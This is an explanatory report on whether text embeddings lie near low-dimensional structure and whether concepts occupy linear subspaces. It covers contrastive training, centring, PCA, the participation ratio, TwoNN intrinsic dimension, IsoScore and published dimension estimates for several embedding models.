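# Low-dimensional structure in text embeddings, and whether concepts occupy linear subspaces

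## Text embeddings and the two claims made about them

A text embedding is a list of numbers that a computer model produces to represent a sentence or a whole document. The list has a fixed length, usually between a few hundred and a few thousand numbers, whether the text is a three-word query or a long article. Developers train these models to give texts with similar meanings similar lists, so a computer can compare meanings by arithmetic. OpenAI's *Vector embeddings*, a guide for developers, includes search, clustering, recommendations, anomaly detection and classification among the uses. A search system, for instance, embeds every document in advance, embeds each query as it arrives, and returns the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's.

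*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) traces the idea of representing meaning as a position in space to the psychologist Charles Osgood, whose group scored words in 1957 for pleasantness, intensity of emotion and degree of control. "Heartbreak" scored (2.5, 5.7, 3.6) and "courageous" scored (8.0, 5.5, 7.4). A modern embedding has far more numbers, and none has a readable meaning by itself, although together they capture how texts relate (Durstewitz and Buehler, 2026, *Concept Representations in Vector Space*). Many researchers nevertheless think that embeddings retain some of the structure of Osgood's scales. They claim that embeddings vary along far fewer dimensions than they have numbers, and that a concept, meaning a property of a text that can take different values, such as sentiment, occupies its own line or flat region.

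### Four kinds of vector

In this report, a vector is a list of numbers, called coordinates. The ambient dimension of a set of vectors is the number of coordinates in each vector. Researchers use "embedding" for several kinds of vector, and much of the evidence on the two claims comes from kinds other than text embeddings.

The oldest kind of text embedding is the word vector, a single fixed list of numbers for each word. In the simplest version, the numbers count how often other words occur near it. Jurafsky and Martin report that in Wikipedia text, "pie" occurs near "cherry" 442 times and near "digital" 5 times, while "computer" occurs near "cherry" twice and near "digital" 1,670 times. Words with similar neighbours get similar counts. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe learn much shorter vectors, typically of 300 coordinates, from the same sort of information. A word has the same vector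 in every sentence, so "mouse" has one vector for both the rodent and the computer accessory.

Similarly, a language model starts by splitting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It stores one fixed vector, called a token embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. Each successive layer then recomputes every token's vector based on the other tokens, and the resulting vector is called a hidden state. The hidden state for "mouse" therefore differs between a sentence about cheese and a sentence about keyboards. A text embedding is one vector for the entire text, which a model usually forms by combining hidden states.

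Findings about one kind of embedding need not carry over to another. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) tested SimCSE, a model built to embed sentences, alongside word2vec and several large language models. SimCSE often beat the language models at judging whether two sentences were similar, but when given single words it solved only 2.5% of word analogies ("man is to king as woman is to what?") by vector arithmetic, against 32% for word2vec. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that a claim about how a model represents a concept is not well defined until one specifies the model, the place inside it, the definition of the concept and the test data. Its table of evidence for and against the second claim covers many language models but no text-embedding models.

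### How developers train a text-embedding model

Most current text-embedding models are built from general language models. Developers turn the model's many hidden states into one vector, a step called pooling. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) averages the final vectors of all the tokens and passes the average through a learned linear map, which yields 3,072 coordinates. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead appends a marker to the end of the text and uses the last-layer hidden state at that marker, which has 1,024 to 4,096 coordinates depending on model size.

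Pooling alone gives a poor measure of similarity, so the developers go on to contrastive training. Each training example contains an anchor text such as a search query, a positive text that belongs with it, and several negative texts that do not. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*, give the standard loss, the quantity that training reduces:

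loss = −log [ e^(c₊/τ) / ( e^(c₊/τ) + Σ e^(cᵢ/τ) ) ]

Here c₊ is the anchor's similarity to the positive text, each cᵢ is its similarity to one of the negatives, and the temperature τ is a small constant that magnifies differences between these similarities. The similarity is normally the cosine, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is defined below. The fraction in brackets is close to 1 when the positive text scores well above all the negatives.

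*Giga-Embeddings* (Kolodin, Krasnoperov and colleagues, 2026) uses one positive, seven negatives and a temperature of 0.02 in the later stages of training. With these settings, small differences in cosine change the loss a lot. If all eight candidates have a cosine of 0.80 with the anchor, the fraction is one eighth and the loss is 2.08. If the negatives fall to 0.70 while the positive stays at 0.80, the fraction rises to about 0.95 and the loss drops to 0.05. The loss depends only on the differences between the cosines, so adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change it.

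The training pairs therefore determine what "similar" means. The Qwen3 team had a language model write about 150 million pairs for a first stage of training, then kept about 12 million of the better ones for a second. In data for a search engine, a complaint about a film may well match a query about that film. In data built from a sentiment classification task, texts with the same label form the positive pairs, so the complaint is paired with other complaints. The loss doesn't require the model to give sentiment its own direction, so any such direction would be a by-product of fitting millions of comparisons.

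### A toy example and the algebra it needs

An example small enough to check by hand makes the geometry concrete. Its numbers are invented and do not come from any model. Suppose texts differ in only two ways. Sentiment s is +1 for praise and −1 for complaint, topic t is +1 for films and −1 for restaurants, and the four combinations are equally common. The embedding of a text is

s(1, 0, 0) + t(0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 2).

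| Text | s | t | Embedding | After centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film praise | +1 | +1 | (1.6, 0.8, 2) | (1.6, 0.8, 0) |
| Film complaint | −1 | +1 | (−0.4, 0.8, 2) | (−0.4, 0.8, 0) |
| Restaurant praise | +1 | −1 | (0.4, −0.8, 2) | (0.4, −0.8, 0) |
| Restaurant complaint | −1 | −1 | (−1.6, −0.8, 2) | (−1.6, −0.8, 0) |

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For film praise and restaurant complaint it is (1.6 × −1.6) + (0.8 × −0.8) + (2 × 2) = 0.8. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself, which is √7.2 for both texts. Dividing the dot product by the two lengths gives the cosine, which depends only on the angle between the vectors. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite. The cosine for these two texts is 0.8/7.2, or about 0.11.

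That score is odd for two texts that differ in every respect the example allows. It arises because the third coordinate equals 2 for every text, which makes them all look somewhat alike. Centring removes this shared coordinate by subtracting the mean of all the embeddings, here (0, 0, 2), from each one. The cosine of film praise with restaurant complaint is then −1. The cosine of film praise with film complaint, which share a topic but differ in sentiment, falls from 0.68 to 0.

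Real text embeddings also have a shared component, which can be large. In *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, Ren, Sun and Liang (2025) averaged the embeddings of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences. In five models that give every embedding a length of 1, the length of the mean vector ranged from 0.19 to 0.85. The average cosine between two random texts is the square of this length, so it ranged from about 0.04 to 0.72. The contrastive loss does not directly penalise such an offset because it depends only on differences between cosines. In *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026), centring reduced the similarity between successive averages of text embeddings from about 0.96 to between 0.36 and 0.39. Centring has a similar effect on hidden states. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) reports that it reduced the mean cosine between the centres of clusters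 of hidden states in a small language model from 0.362 to 0.002.

Centring has its own pitfalls. If a collection has only two texts, centring makes their cosine −1 whatever they are about, unless their vectors are identical. More generally, *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves that K centred vectors of equal length have an average pairwise cosine of exactly −1/(K − 1), so that average carries no information about meaning. The toy vectors differ in length, but their six cosines (−1 twice and 0 four times) also average −1/3, and only the pattern of which pairs have a cosine of −1 is informative. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) warns that rescaling centred vectors to a common length exaggerates small deviations among texts close to the average. In one collection of stories, this rescaling reversed a real difference between two groups.

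Centring also simplifies measuring spread. The variance of a coordinate is its average squared difference from its mean, and the covariance of two coordinates is the average product of their differences from their means. In the example, the three coordinates have variances of 1.36, 0.64 and 0. The first two have a covariance of 0.48, which is positive because texts that score high on one tend to score high on the other. The covariance matrix, a table of all the variances and covariances, is enough to calculate the spread along any direction, including diagonal ones.

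A subspace is a line or plane through the origin, or its flat counterpart in more dimensions. It contains every point reachable by adding multiples of a few chosen vectors. Projecting a vector onto a subspace replaces it with the nearest point in that subspace. For a line along a unit vector u, that point is u multiplied by the vector's dot product with u. The projection of centred film praise onto the sentiment line, the line through (1, 0, 0), is (1.6, 0, 0), and the remainder is (0, 0.8, 0). Restaurant praise projects to only (0.4, 0, 0), though it has the same sentiment. The topic vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) has a cosine of 0.6 with the sentiment vector, so projection onto the sentiment line also picks up some topic, even though sentiment and topic are statistically unrelated in this example.

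### Two claims, and why neither implies the other

The first claim is that text embeddings, taken as a whole, concentrate near a low-dimensional surface, possibly a curved one. This is a case of the manifold hypothesis, which *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) states as an observation about data with many coordinates. One sign of it in text embeddings is redundancy. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (Tsukagoshi and Sasano, 2025) reports that discarding three quarters of the coordinates reduced performance very little. The claim does not involve concepts, so one can test it on unlabelled texts.

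The second claim is about individual concepts, and testing it requires labels. It is usually called the linear representation hypothesis, though *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation* (2025) also calls it the linear subspace hypothesis. Roughly, the hypothesis is that each concept has its own line or flat subspace, that changing the concept moves the vector in a consistent way within it, and that a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates can recover the concept's value. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and found that many of them assume the hypothesis to justify a method without testing it.

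Both claims hold in the toy example. After centring, the embeddings of the four texts lie in a two-dimensional plane within the three-dimensional space. Going from complaint to praise adds (2, 0, 0) for both films and restaurants, so sentiment varies along a single line.

Swapping the labels on the two restaurant texts makes the second claim false but leaves the first true. Now (−1.6, −0.8, 2) stands for praise and (0.4, −0.8, 2) for complaint. The four points have not moved, so any measure of the cloud's dimension gives the same answer. But no single direction stands for praise, because going from complaint to praise adds 2 to the first coordinate for films and subtracts 2 for restaurants. There is also no straight line across the plane that separates the praise texts from the complaints.

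The reverse case occurs, for example, when vectors have 1,000 coordinates and each of 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no properties sets a different coordinate to +1 or −1, with all combinations equally common. Each property then corresponds exactly to its own line, and the cloud spreads equally in all 1,000 directions. Concepts can even outnumber coordinates if their subspaces are only nearly perpendicular, a possibility that *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses for language models. Finding many concepts with their own directions is therefore no evidence that the cloud is low-dimensional.

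*The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a study of hidden states in real models, also gives separate figures for the two quantities. It puts the signal that distinguishes correct from incorrect at 2 to 8 dimensions. The cloud of points around that signal has an intrinsic dimension of 8 to 12, meaning that small movements within it take about that many coordinates to describe.

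## What dimension means for a cloud of vectors

The dimension of a cloud of vectors can mean at least six quantities, and for a single cloud they can range from 1 to 1,000. The simplest is the ambient dimension, the number of coordinates in each vector, which is 3 in the toy example. The developer chooses it when designing the model, so it carries no information about the texts. The other five depend on where the vectors lie.

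### Rank and principal components

The rank of a set of vectors is the dimension of the smallest subspace that contains them all. The four toy embeddings have rank 3, because no plane through the origin contains all of them. Centring sets the third coordinate to 0 for every text, and the rank falls to 2.

Exact rank is of little use for real embeddings. It counts every direction in which the vectors vary at all, so rounding errors alone can push it to its maximum. Sample size also limits it, since 500 centred vectors have a rank of at most 499 whatever the model. Researchers therefore usually weight each direction by how much the embeddings vary along it.

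Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to do this. The first principal component is the direction along which the centred vectors have the largest variance. Each later component has the largest variance among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, the directions that the matrix stretches without turning. The stretching factor for each direction, its eigenvalue, is the variance along that direction.

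In the toy example, the covariance matrix for the first two coordinates has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Multiplying it by (2, 1) gives (3.2, 1.6), which is 1.6 times (2, 1). Multiplying it by (1, −2) gives (0.4, −0.8), which is 0.4 times (1, −2). The eigenvalues are therefore 1.6 and 0.4, and the first component accounts for 1.6/2, or 80%, of the variance.

That first component, (2, 1), lies halfway between the sentiment vector (1, 0) and the topic vector (0.6, 0.8), about 27 degrees from each. Film praise scores 1.79 along it and restaurant complaint scores −1.79, but film complaint and restaurant praise both score 0. PCA finds the direction of greatest variance without using labels, and here that direction mixes the two concepts.

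A common way to get a dimension from PCA is to count the components needed to reach a chosen share of the variance. The result depends on the share chosen, so the toy cloud has one dimension at a threshold of 80% and two at 90%.

### The participation ratio

The participation ratio avoids a threshold. For eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, λₙ it is

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²).

If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are 0, the ratio is D. If the eigenvalues are unequal, it can fall between whole numbers. The toy example gives (1.6 + 0.4)² / (1.6² + 0.4²) = 4/2.72, or about 1.47. Del Giudice (2020) explains this kind of measure as the number of perpendicular directions with equal variance that would be equivalent to the actual spread. From here on, "effective dimension" means the participation ratio of the covariance eigenvalues.

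Unlike rank, the participation ratio barely responds to directions with very little variance. Adding a third direction with a variance of 0.0001 to the toy cloud raises the rank from 2 to 3, but the participation ratio only from 1.4706 to 1.4707. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) call the ratio a soft count of eigenvalues and cite a finding that if it is γ, the γ largest components typically explain 70–80% of the variance. The share can be lower. If one direction has a variance of 100 and 1,000 others have 0.1 each, the ratio is about 4, but the top four components explain only about half of the variance.

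Two papers can also report different participation ratios for the same vectors, for instance if only one of them centres the vectors. Without centring, the constant coordinate of the toy embeddings adds a third eigenvalue of 4, and the ratio is 1.92 instead of 1.47. If the constant were 20 instead of 2, the uncentred ratio would be 1.01, because the third eigenvalue would be far larger than the other two.

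Another reason is the choice of input. Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, applies the formula to singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. This gives 1.8 for the toy cloud. Hadfield also says that any sensible measure should lie between 1 and the ambient dimension, equal m when the data spread equally over m directions, and stay the same when the cloud is rotated, shifted or uniformly rescaled. The formula meets these conditions with either input, so they don't determine which number is right.

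Small samples bias the ratio downwards. For normally distributed vectors, 1 over the estimate is roughly 1 over the true value plus 1 over the number of vectors. In a sample of 1,000 texts, a cloud with a true ratio of 1,000 appears to have about 500 dimensions. A cloud with a true ratio of 20 appears to have 19.6, so the bias is small when the dimension is far below the sample size. Chun and colleagues correct the bias by excluding from the averages any product in which the same input appears more than once. They apply a similar correction to data that include only some of the coordinates, as is usual with brain recordings but not with text embeddings.

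### Intrinsic dimension and the TwoNN estimator

Rank, PCA and the participation ratio describe a cloud of vectors by its straight directions, while intrinsic dimension allows for curvature. *Curvature-Aware Radius Shrinkage for Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2026) defines intrinsic dimension as the smallest number of local coordinates needed to describe a surface near any of its points. The Earth's surface occupies three-dimensional space but has an intrinsic dimension of 2, because latitude and longitude fix a position on it.

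Real data consists only of scattered points, so one must infer the surface from them. In work on embeddings, the most common method for estimating the surface's dimension is TwoNN ("two nearest neighbours"), which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. It uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours.

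The derivation is short. Suppose that the points around a given text lie at random, with constant density, on a surface of dimension d. Once we know r₂, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius r₂. The volume of a ball grows as the d-th power of its radius, so a ball m times smaller in radius has (1/m)ᵈ of the volume. The probability that the nearest neighbour lies inside that smaller ball is therefore

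P(r₂/r₁ > m) = m⁻ᵈ.

This is a Pareto law with exponent d. It does not depend on the density, because packing the points more tightly shrinks both distances by the same factor. The median ratio is √2, or about 1.41, in two dimensions and only about 1.035 in 20 dimensions.

Under this law, the natural logarithm of r₂/r₁ has an average of 1/d. The estimate is thus the number of points divided by the sum of the log ratios:

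d ≈ N / [log(r₂/r₁) for point 1 + … + log(r₂/r₁) for point N].

This is also the value of d that makes the observed ratios most probable. Suppose five points have ratios of 1.05, 1.2, 1.4, 1.8 and 3.0. Their logarithms are 0.049, 0.182, 0.336, 0.588 and 1.099, which add up to 2.254, so the estimate is 5/2.254, or about 2.2.

Published TwoNN values may come from different versions of this calculation. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, replace N with N − 1 to remove a small bias, which gives 1.8 for the five points. Facco and colleagues instead plot −log(1 − F) against log(r₂/r₁), where F is the share of points with that ratio or a smaller one, and fit a straight line through the origin. The slope is the estimate, and it is 2.7 for the five points if we leave out the largest ratio, for which F is 1 and the logarithm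 is infinite. The versions converge as the sample grows. With five points, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 4.5. With 10,000 independent ratios, the standard error is about 1% of the estimate, so bias is the greater concern.

### What biases the TwoNN estimate

The method assumes that the density of points is roughly constant out to each point's second neighbour. Facco and colleagues tested the method on three artificial clouds of 2,500 points each. The estimates were 14.09 for a 14-dimensional cube with opposite faces joined to remove its edges, and 2.01 for a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. The third cloud had 20 dimensions and many extreme outliers, and its estimate was 6.05 because a few very large ratios pulled the fitted line down. Discarding the 10% of points with the largest ratios raised this estimate to 22.16 and barely changed the other two.

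A curved surface such as the rolled sheet looks flat from close up, so curvature need not be a problem. Curvature becomes a problem when the points are so sparse that a text's nearest neighbours lie around a bend or on another fold. Sparseness is hard to avoid in high dimensions. Denti and colleagues note that the number of points needed to fill a surface evenly grows exponentially with its dimension, and that estimates for high-dimensional data are best read as lower bounds. Hadfield likewise found that TwoNN underestimated the dimension of artificial data.

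Noise usually has the opposite effect and raises the estimate. Denti and colleagues generated 5,000 points along a spiral, which has an intrinsic dimension of 1, and added random noise to all three coordinates. The estimate rose to 2.99 because, at the scale of the nearest neighbours, the noise had spread the points in every direction. Collecting more data makes this worse, because the neighbours get closer and the noise makes up more of the distance between them.

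Facco and colleagues repeat the TwoNN estimate on random subsamples of different sizes and look for a range of sizes where it stays level. For a plane with slight noise in 20 further directions, the estimate levelled off at 2 with about 1,000 points and rose in larger samples. For images of handwritten 2s, it levelled off at 13.4 with 300 to 500 images and was higher on the full set of 1,032. Without this check, we can't tell whether a single TwoNN value describes the surface or the noise.

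Duplicates are a particular problem with text, because collections often contain copied passages. An exact copy makes r₁ zero and the ratio infinite. A near-copy can distort the estimate almost as much. In a 20-dimensional cloud, the average log ratio is 0.05. If 1% of the points have a near-copy 100 times closer than their next neighbour, each of those points contributes log 100, or 4.6. This raises the average to 0.096 and lowers the estimate from 20 to about 10.5. *Less is More* (2025), a study of hidden states, removes duplicate vectors before estimating anything.

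TwoNN also treats the ratios as independent, although nearby points share neighbours. This seems to matter less, since Denti and colleagues report that thinning the sample to remove shared neighbours makes little difference.

### Clouds on which the measures disagree

Four artificial clouds show how far apart the measures can be. All values are exact and refer to centred vectors.

| Cloud | Rank | Variance in first component | Participation ratio | Intrinsic dimension |
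|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy example | 2 | 80% | 1.47 | 0 |
| Circle | 2 | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| Winding curve | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 |
| Two clusters | 51 | 89% | 1.27 | 50 |

The toy example has an intrinsic dimension of 0 because its texts occupy only four isolated positions. If sentiment and topic could vary by degrees, the texts would fill part of the plane and the intrinsic dimension would be 2.

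A circle needs a plane to contain it, but one angle specifies a position on it. Keeping only one principal component folds the circle flat, so points on opposite sides land in the same place. Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy (2025), in *Statistical exploration of the Manifold Hypothesis*, found a similar pattern in 72 photographs of a car, taken every five degrees around it. Each photograph is a vector of 110,592 pixel values. The first three principal components show a bent and twisted loop, which reflects the single angle that the photographer varied, but even 20 components account for only 91.5% of the variance.

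The winding curve is an extreme case of this. An angle θ varies evenly around a full turn, and each point has the 1,000 coordinates cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ and so on up to cos 500θ and sin 500θ. Every coordinate has a variance of ½, and no two are correlated. Measures based on the covariance matrix therefore cannot distinguish this curve from a ball that fills all 1,000 dimensions, even though θ alone determines each point. TwoNN would also give a misleading estimate from a small sample. With only 100 points, most nearest neighbours are about as far apart as random pairs, so the distances don't reveal the curve.

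A cloud can have a low intrinsic dimension without lying in a low-dimensional flat subspace. Near any one point, a smooth curve stays close to a line and a smooth surface stays close to a plane. But the line or plane can tilt from point to point, and a subspace that holds the entire cloud must include all of those directions. A cloud inside a flat subspace of dimension k, however, always has an intrinsic dimension of at most k.

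The two clusters reverse the pattern. Their centres are 40 units apart along one direction, and the points within each cluster vary in 50 other directions, with a variance of 1 in each. The gap between the centres dominates the covariance matrix, so the participation ratio is close to 1, but describing a small movement within either cluster takes 50 coordinates. Hadfield found a smaller difference in a cloud of 1,000 points in a plane, which had a dimension of 1.514 by the singular-value formula and 1.942 by TwoNN. Neither the participation ratio nor the intrinsic dimension sets a limit on the other.

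Intrinsic dimension can also vary within a cloud. *Less is More* applies TwoNN separately to the neighbourhood of each hidden state and finds that the estimates vary widely between regions. A single figure for such a cloud is an average that may not describe any region well.

### The dimension a task needs

A developer who wants to store shorter vectors needs to know the smallest dimension at which a given task still works acceptably. Tsukagoshi and Sasano measure this by keeping only the first d coordinates of each text embedding and repeating the test for smaller and smaller d. They also tried random coordinates and PCA, and the general trends were much the same.

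In the toy example, the number of dimensions needed depends on the task and the method of reduction. The first coordinate is 1.6 or 0.4 for praise and −0.4 or −1.6 for complaint, so its sign gives the sentiment. No cut-off on that coordinate separates films from restaurants, so a developer who keeps coordinates in order needs the first two to identify the topic. Although the first principal component captures 80% of the variance, keeping only that component fails for both tasks because film complaint and restaurant praise have the same value on it.

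If a weighted sum of coordinates can recover a yes-or-no property, a single dimension in the right direction is enough to capture it. This holds even in the earlier cloud of 1,000 unrelated properties. Good classification with very few dimensions is therefore weak evidence about how many dimensions the cloud has. Search is a harder test because it must distinguish texts that differ in many ways.

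### Isotropy and IsoScore

A cloud is isotropic if it has the same variance in every direction, meaning that all eigenvalues of its covariance matrix are equal. Otherwise it is anisotropic. Many studies of hidden states have measured isotropy by the average cosine between random pairs of vectors. Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) show in *IsoScore* that this is a mistake, because the average cosine measures the shared offset described earlier rather than the spread. Centring the cloud brings the average cosine to about 0, whatever the cloud's shape.

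Their alternative, IsoScore, starts from the n variances along the principal components. It rescales this list to a length of √n, takes its distance from a list of n ones, and converts the distance to a score between 0 and 1. The squared distance works out as 2n − 2√(n × PR), and the remaining steps cancel most of the constants, which leaves

IsoScore = (PR − 1) / (n − 1).

IsoScore is thus the participation ratio on a different scale. In three dimensions, a line scores 0, a disk 0.5, and a ball 1. The toy cloud scores 0.24.

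Because n is the ambient dimension, the same participation ratio gives a lower IsoScore when the vectors have more coordinates. A participation ratio of 100 corresponds to an IsoScore of 0.097 for embeddings with 1,024 coordinates and 0.024 for embeddings with 4,096. A larger model may therefore score lower because its embeddings have more coordinates, even if the cloud is no narrower.

IsoScore also inherits the small-sample bias. Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, tested this with a 768-dimensional normal distribution with variances of 10, 6, 4 and 4 in four directions and 1 in all others. Its participation ratio is about 666, and they give its correct IsoScore as 0.86. They found that samples scored far too low unless they had many more points than dimensions. For 700 points, the participation-ratio approximation above implies a score of about 0.44. To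 reduce the bias, they blend the sample's covariance matrix with one from a larger sample.

### What rescaling changes

The coordinates of an embedding have no natural units, so it matters which measures change when the coordinates are rescaled. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) sorts common measures by the transformations that preserve them. Any invertible linear map preserves the rank of centred vectors, even if it stretches some directions more than others. Only rotation, shifting and uniform scaling preserve the participation ratio, the leading principal components and estimates of intrinsic dimension from neighbour distances. The same is true of IsoScore, since it depends only on the participation ratio and n. Uniform scaling changes distances and can change the number of eigenvalues above a fixed cut-off.

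Multiplying the first toy coordinate by 10 leaves the rank at 2, and a weighted sum can still recover both sentiment and topic exactly. But the participation ratio drops from 1.47 to 1.01, and the first principal component carries 99.7% of the variance. That component also now lies within about two degrees of the sentiment vector, so a researcher could conclude that PCA had discovered sentiment when only the units had changed. Whitening, which rescales the cloud along its principal components until their variances are equal, raises the participation ratio to 2.

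Smooth, reversible distortions preserve the true intrinsic dimension because they don't change the number of local coordinates. They can still change the TwoNN estimate, because uneven stretching alters which points are neighbours.

Many embedding models also scale every vector to length 1. This is not a linear map, because it divides each vector by its own length, and it can even change the rank. For example, points along a straight line that misses the origin have rank 1 after centring, but scaling them to length 1 moves them onto an arc, which has rank 2.

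## How many dimensions text embeddings use in practice

Estimates of the dimension of text embeddings range from about 11 to several hundred, for vectors with up to 4,096 coordinates. The estimates differ partly because dimension can be measured in different ways, but a single model can also give very different figures depending on the instruction it receives with the text. Tsukagoshi and Sasano made the fullest set of measurements. They estimated the dimension of the cloud of embeddings and separately tested how many coordinates various tasks need.

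### Estimates from 10,000 Wikipedia texts

Many embedding models take a prompt along with the text. gte-Qwen2, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, takes an instruction in plain English, such as to identify the topic of a Reddit post from its title. Nomic, a much smaller model, takes only a prefix such as "clustering:". Tsukagoshi and Sasano embedded the same 10,000 random texts from English Wikipedia under each prompt, so differences in the results between prompts can't come from the texts.

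They calculated the TwoNN intrinsic dimension and the IsoScore for each prompt and averaged them by type of task. Each cell in the table below gives the intrinsic dimension first and then the effective dimension, which is calculated from the IsoScore and the number of coordinates using the formula given earlier.

| Model (coordinates) | Classification | Clustering | Search query | Search passage | Similarity |
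|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gte-Qwen2 (3,584) | 22 / 20 | 11 / 22 | 32 / 280 | 36 / 292 | 38 / 282 |
| E5-mistral (4,096) | 22 / 24 | 13 / 26 | 51 / 313 | 37 / 137 | 34 / 181 |
| SFR-2 (4,096) | 37 / 33 | 16 / 58 | 81 / 458 | 35 / 228 | 42 / 219 |
| mE5-large-inst (1,024) | 22 / 21 | 17 / 42 | 37 / 180 | 36 / 78 | 35 / 144 |
| Nomic (768) | 28 / 120 | 26 / 105 | 35 / 163 | 34 / 149 | 33 / 164 |

For the same texts, the effective dimension of gte-Qwen2's embeddings is 22 with clustering prompts and 282 with similarity prompts. The other three models that take full instructions show the same pattern, while Nomic's effective dimension varies much less across prompts. Tsukagoshi and Sasano suggest that classification and clustering need only the details that distinguish the classes, while search and similarity tasks depend on finer differences between texts.

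Under similarity prompts, the intrinsic dimension of 38 is also far below the effective dimension of 282. Such a gap would appear if the embeddings lay on a curved surface, or if groups of texts each varied in different directions. Part of the gap is probably due to TwoNN, which tends to underestimate high dimensions.

The classification figures need particular caution because the prompts ask the model to rate Amazon reviews or detect toxic comments, but the texts were encyclopedia passages. Embeddings of actual reviews could have a different dimension. Tsukagoshi and Sasano also note that they did not examine how the estimates vary with text length, subject or language.

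Larger models have lower IsoScores, meaning they are less isotropic by this measure, but this is partly because their embeddings have more coordinates. For search queries, E5-small has an IsoScore of 0.44 and E5-large has 0.20. Their effective dimensions are about 170 and 208, so the larger model spreads its variance over more directions.

Contrastive training also seems to increase the number of dimensions that embeddings use. The averaged hidden states of BERT-large, which was trained without it, have an intrinsic dimension of 18 and an effective dimension of about 100. For SimCSE, which starts from BERT-large and adds contrastive training, the figures are 27 and 166.

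### How many coordinates each task needs

Tsukagoshi and Sasano ran their truncation test, which keeps only the first d coordinates, with eight models on 21 English datasets. The classification score is usually the percentage of labels that a simple linear classifier predicts correctly. For clustering, the score measures how well automatic groups match the true categories, and for search, how close to the top of the results the relevant documents appear. The similarity score is a rank correlation with human ratings. These are the results for gte-Qwen2, all out of 100:

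| Coordinates kept | Classification | Clustering | Search | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.34 | 22.88 | 0.39 | 38.43 |
| 8 | 85.73 | 56.13 | 4.78 | 66.49 |
| 32 | 87.16 | 66.08 | 41.43 | 78.19 |
| 128 | 86.85 | 67.52 | 62.17 | 81.52 |
| 512 | 87.14 | 68.06 | 67.64 | 83.44 |
| 3,584 | 87.15 | 68.40 | 69.22 | 84.76 |

E5-large scores 75.69 on text classification using all 1,024 coordinates of its embeddings, and gte-Qwen2 scores higher using only two of its own. Two coordinates are almost useless for search, which keeps improving as coordinates are added, up to the full vector.

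Much of this contrast reflects the tasks. Four of the five classification datasets have two-way labels: two are positive or negative, one is toxic or not, and one is counterfactual or not. The fifth is labeled with reviews' star ratings, which also largely reflect sentiment. A two-way label may need only one direction, whereas clustering involves many more categories and search is harder still.

Simple labels are only part of the explanation. In the earlier cloud of 1,000 unrelated properties, two arbitrary coordinates would almost always miss any given property. But gte-Qwen2 scores 72.87 with two random coordinates and 84.86 with two principal components, which PCA finds without using labels. The label therefore seems to be one of the main sources of variation in these embeddings. The instruction is a likely reason, since it specifies which property matters. E5-large, which receives no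 such instruction, loses accuracy steadily as coordinates are removed.

Tsukagoshi and Sasano also tried UMAP and Isomap, two methods that can flatten a curved surface. These help with clustering when only a few coordinates are kept. With four coordinates, UMAP scores 64.16 on clustering, against 55.63 for PCA. But in search, UMAP never scores above 5.81 and Isomap never above 29.58, even with hundreds of coordinates. Neither method produced a short vector that works for search, even though the intrinsic dimension under search prompts is only 32 to 36.

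### Why deleting coordinates does so little harm

In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) deleted random sets of coordinates from the embeddings of six models. With half the coordinates removed, the models kept between 95.4% and 98.2% of their classification scores on average. On search tasks, five models kept at least 94.6% of their scores, and the sixth, Contriever, kept 87.3%.

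This robustness does not show that the cloud is low-dimensional. A dot product is a sum over coordinates, so a random half of the coordinates gives roughly half of the sum, even if the cloud fills every dimension evenly. For two perpendicular vectors with 1,024 coordinates and no special orientation, a cosine calculated from 512 random coordinates is typically off by about 0.03, from 64 by 0.12, and from 8 by 0.35. Errors of 0.03 matter little for separating praise from complaint, but they can reorder search results whose cosines are nearly equal. Scores that hold up with only a few coordinates, as in gte-Qwen2's classification, are harder to explain this way and give more information about the shape of the cloud.

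To test whether anisotropy was the cause, Takeshita and colleagues trained a language model contrastively and saved checkpoints during training. The checkpoints became more isotropic, but the share of the search score that remained after halving the number of dimensions barely changed. This appears to conflict with Tsukagoshi and Sasano, who link low isotropy to robustness. But the checkpoints' IsoScores only ranged from about 0.07 to 0.08, whereas changing the prompt for gte-Qwen2 changed its IsoScore more than tenfold. The experiment could easily have missed an effect that appears only over a wider range.

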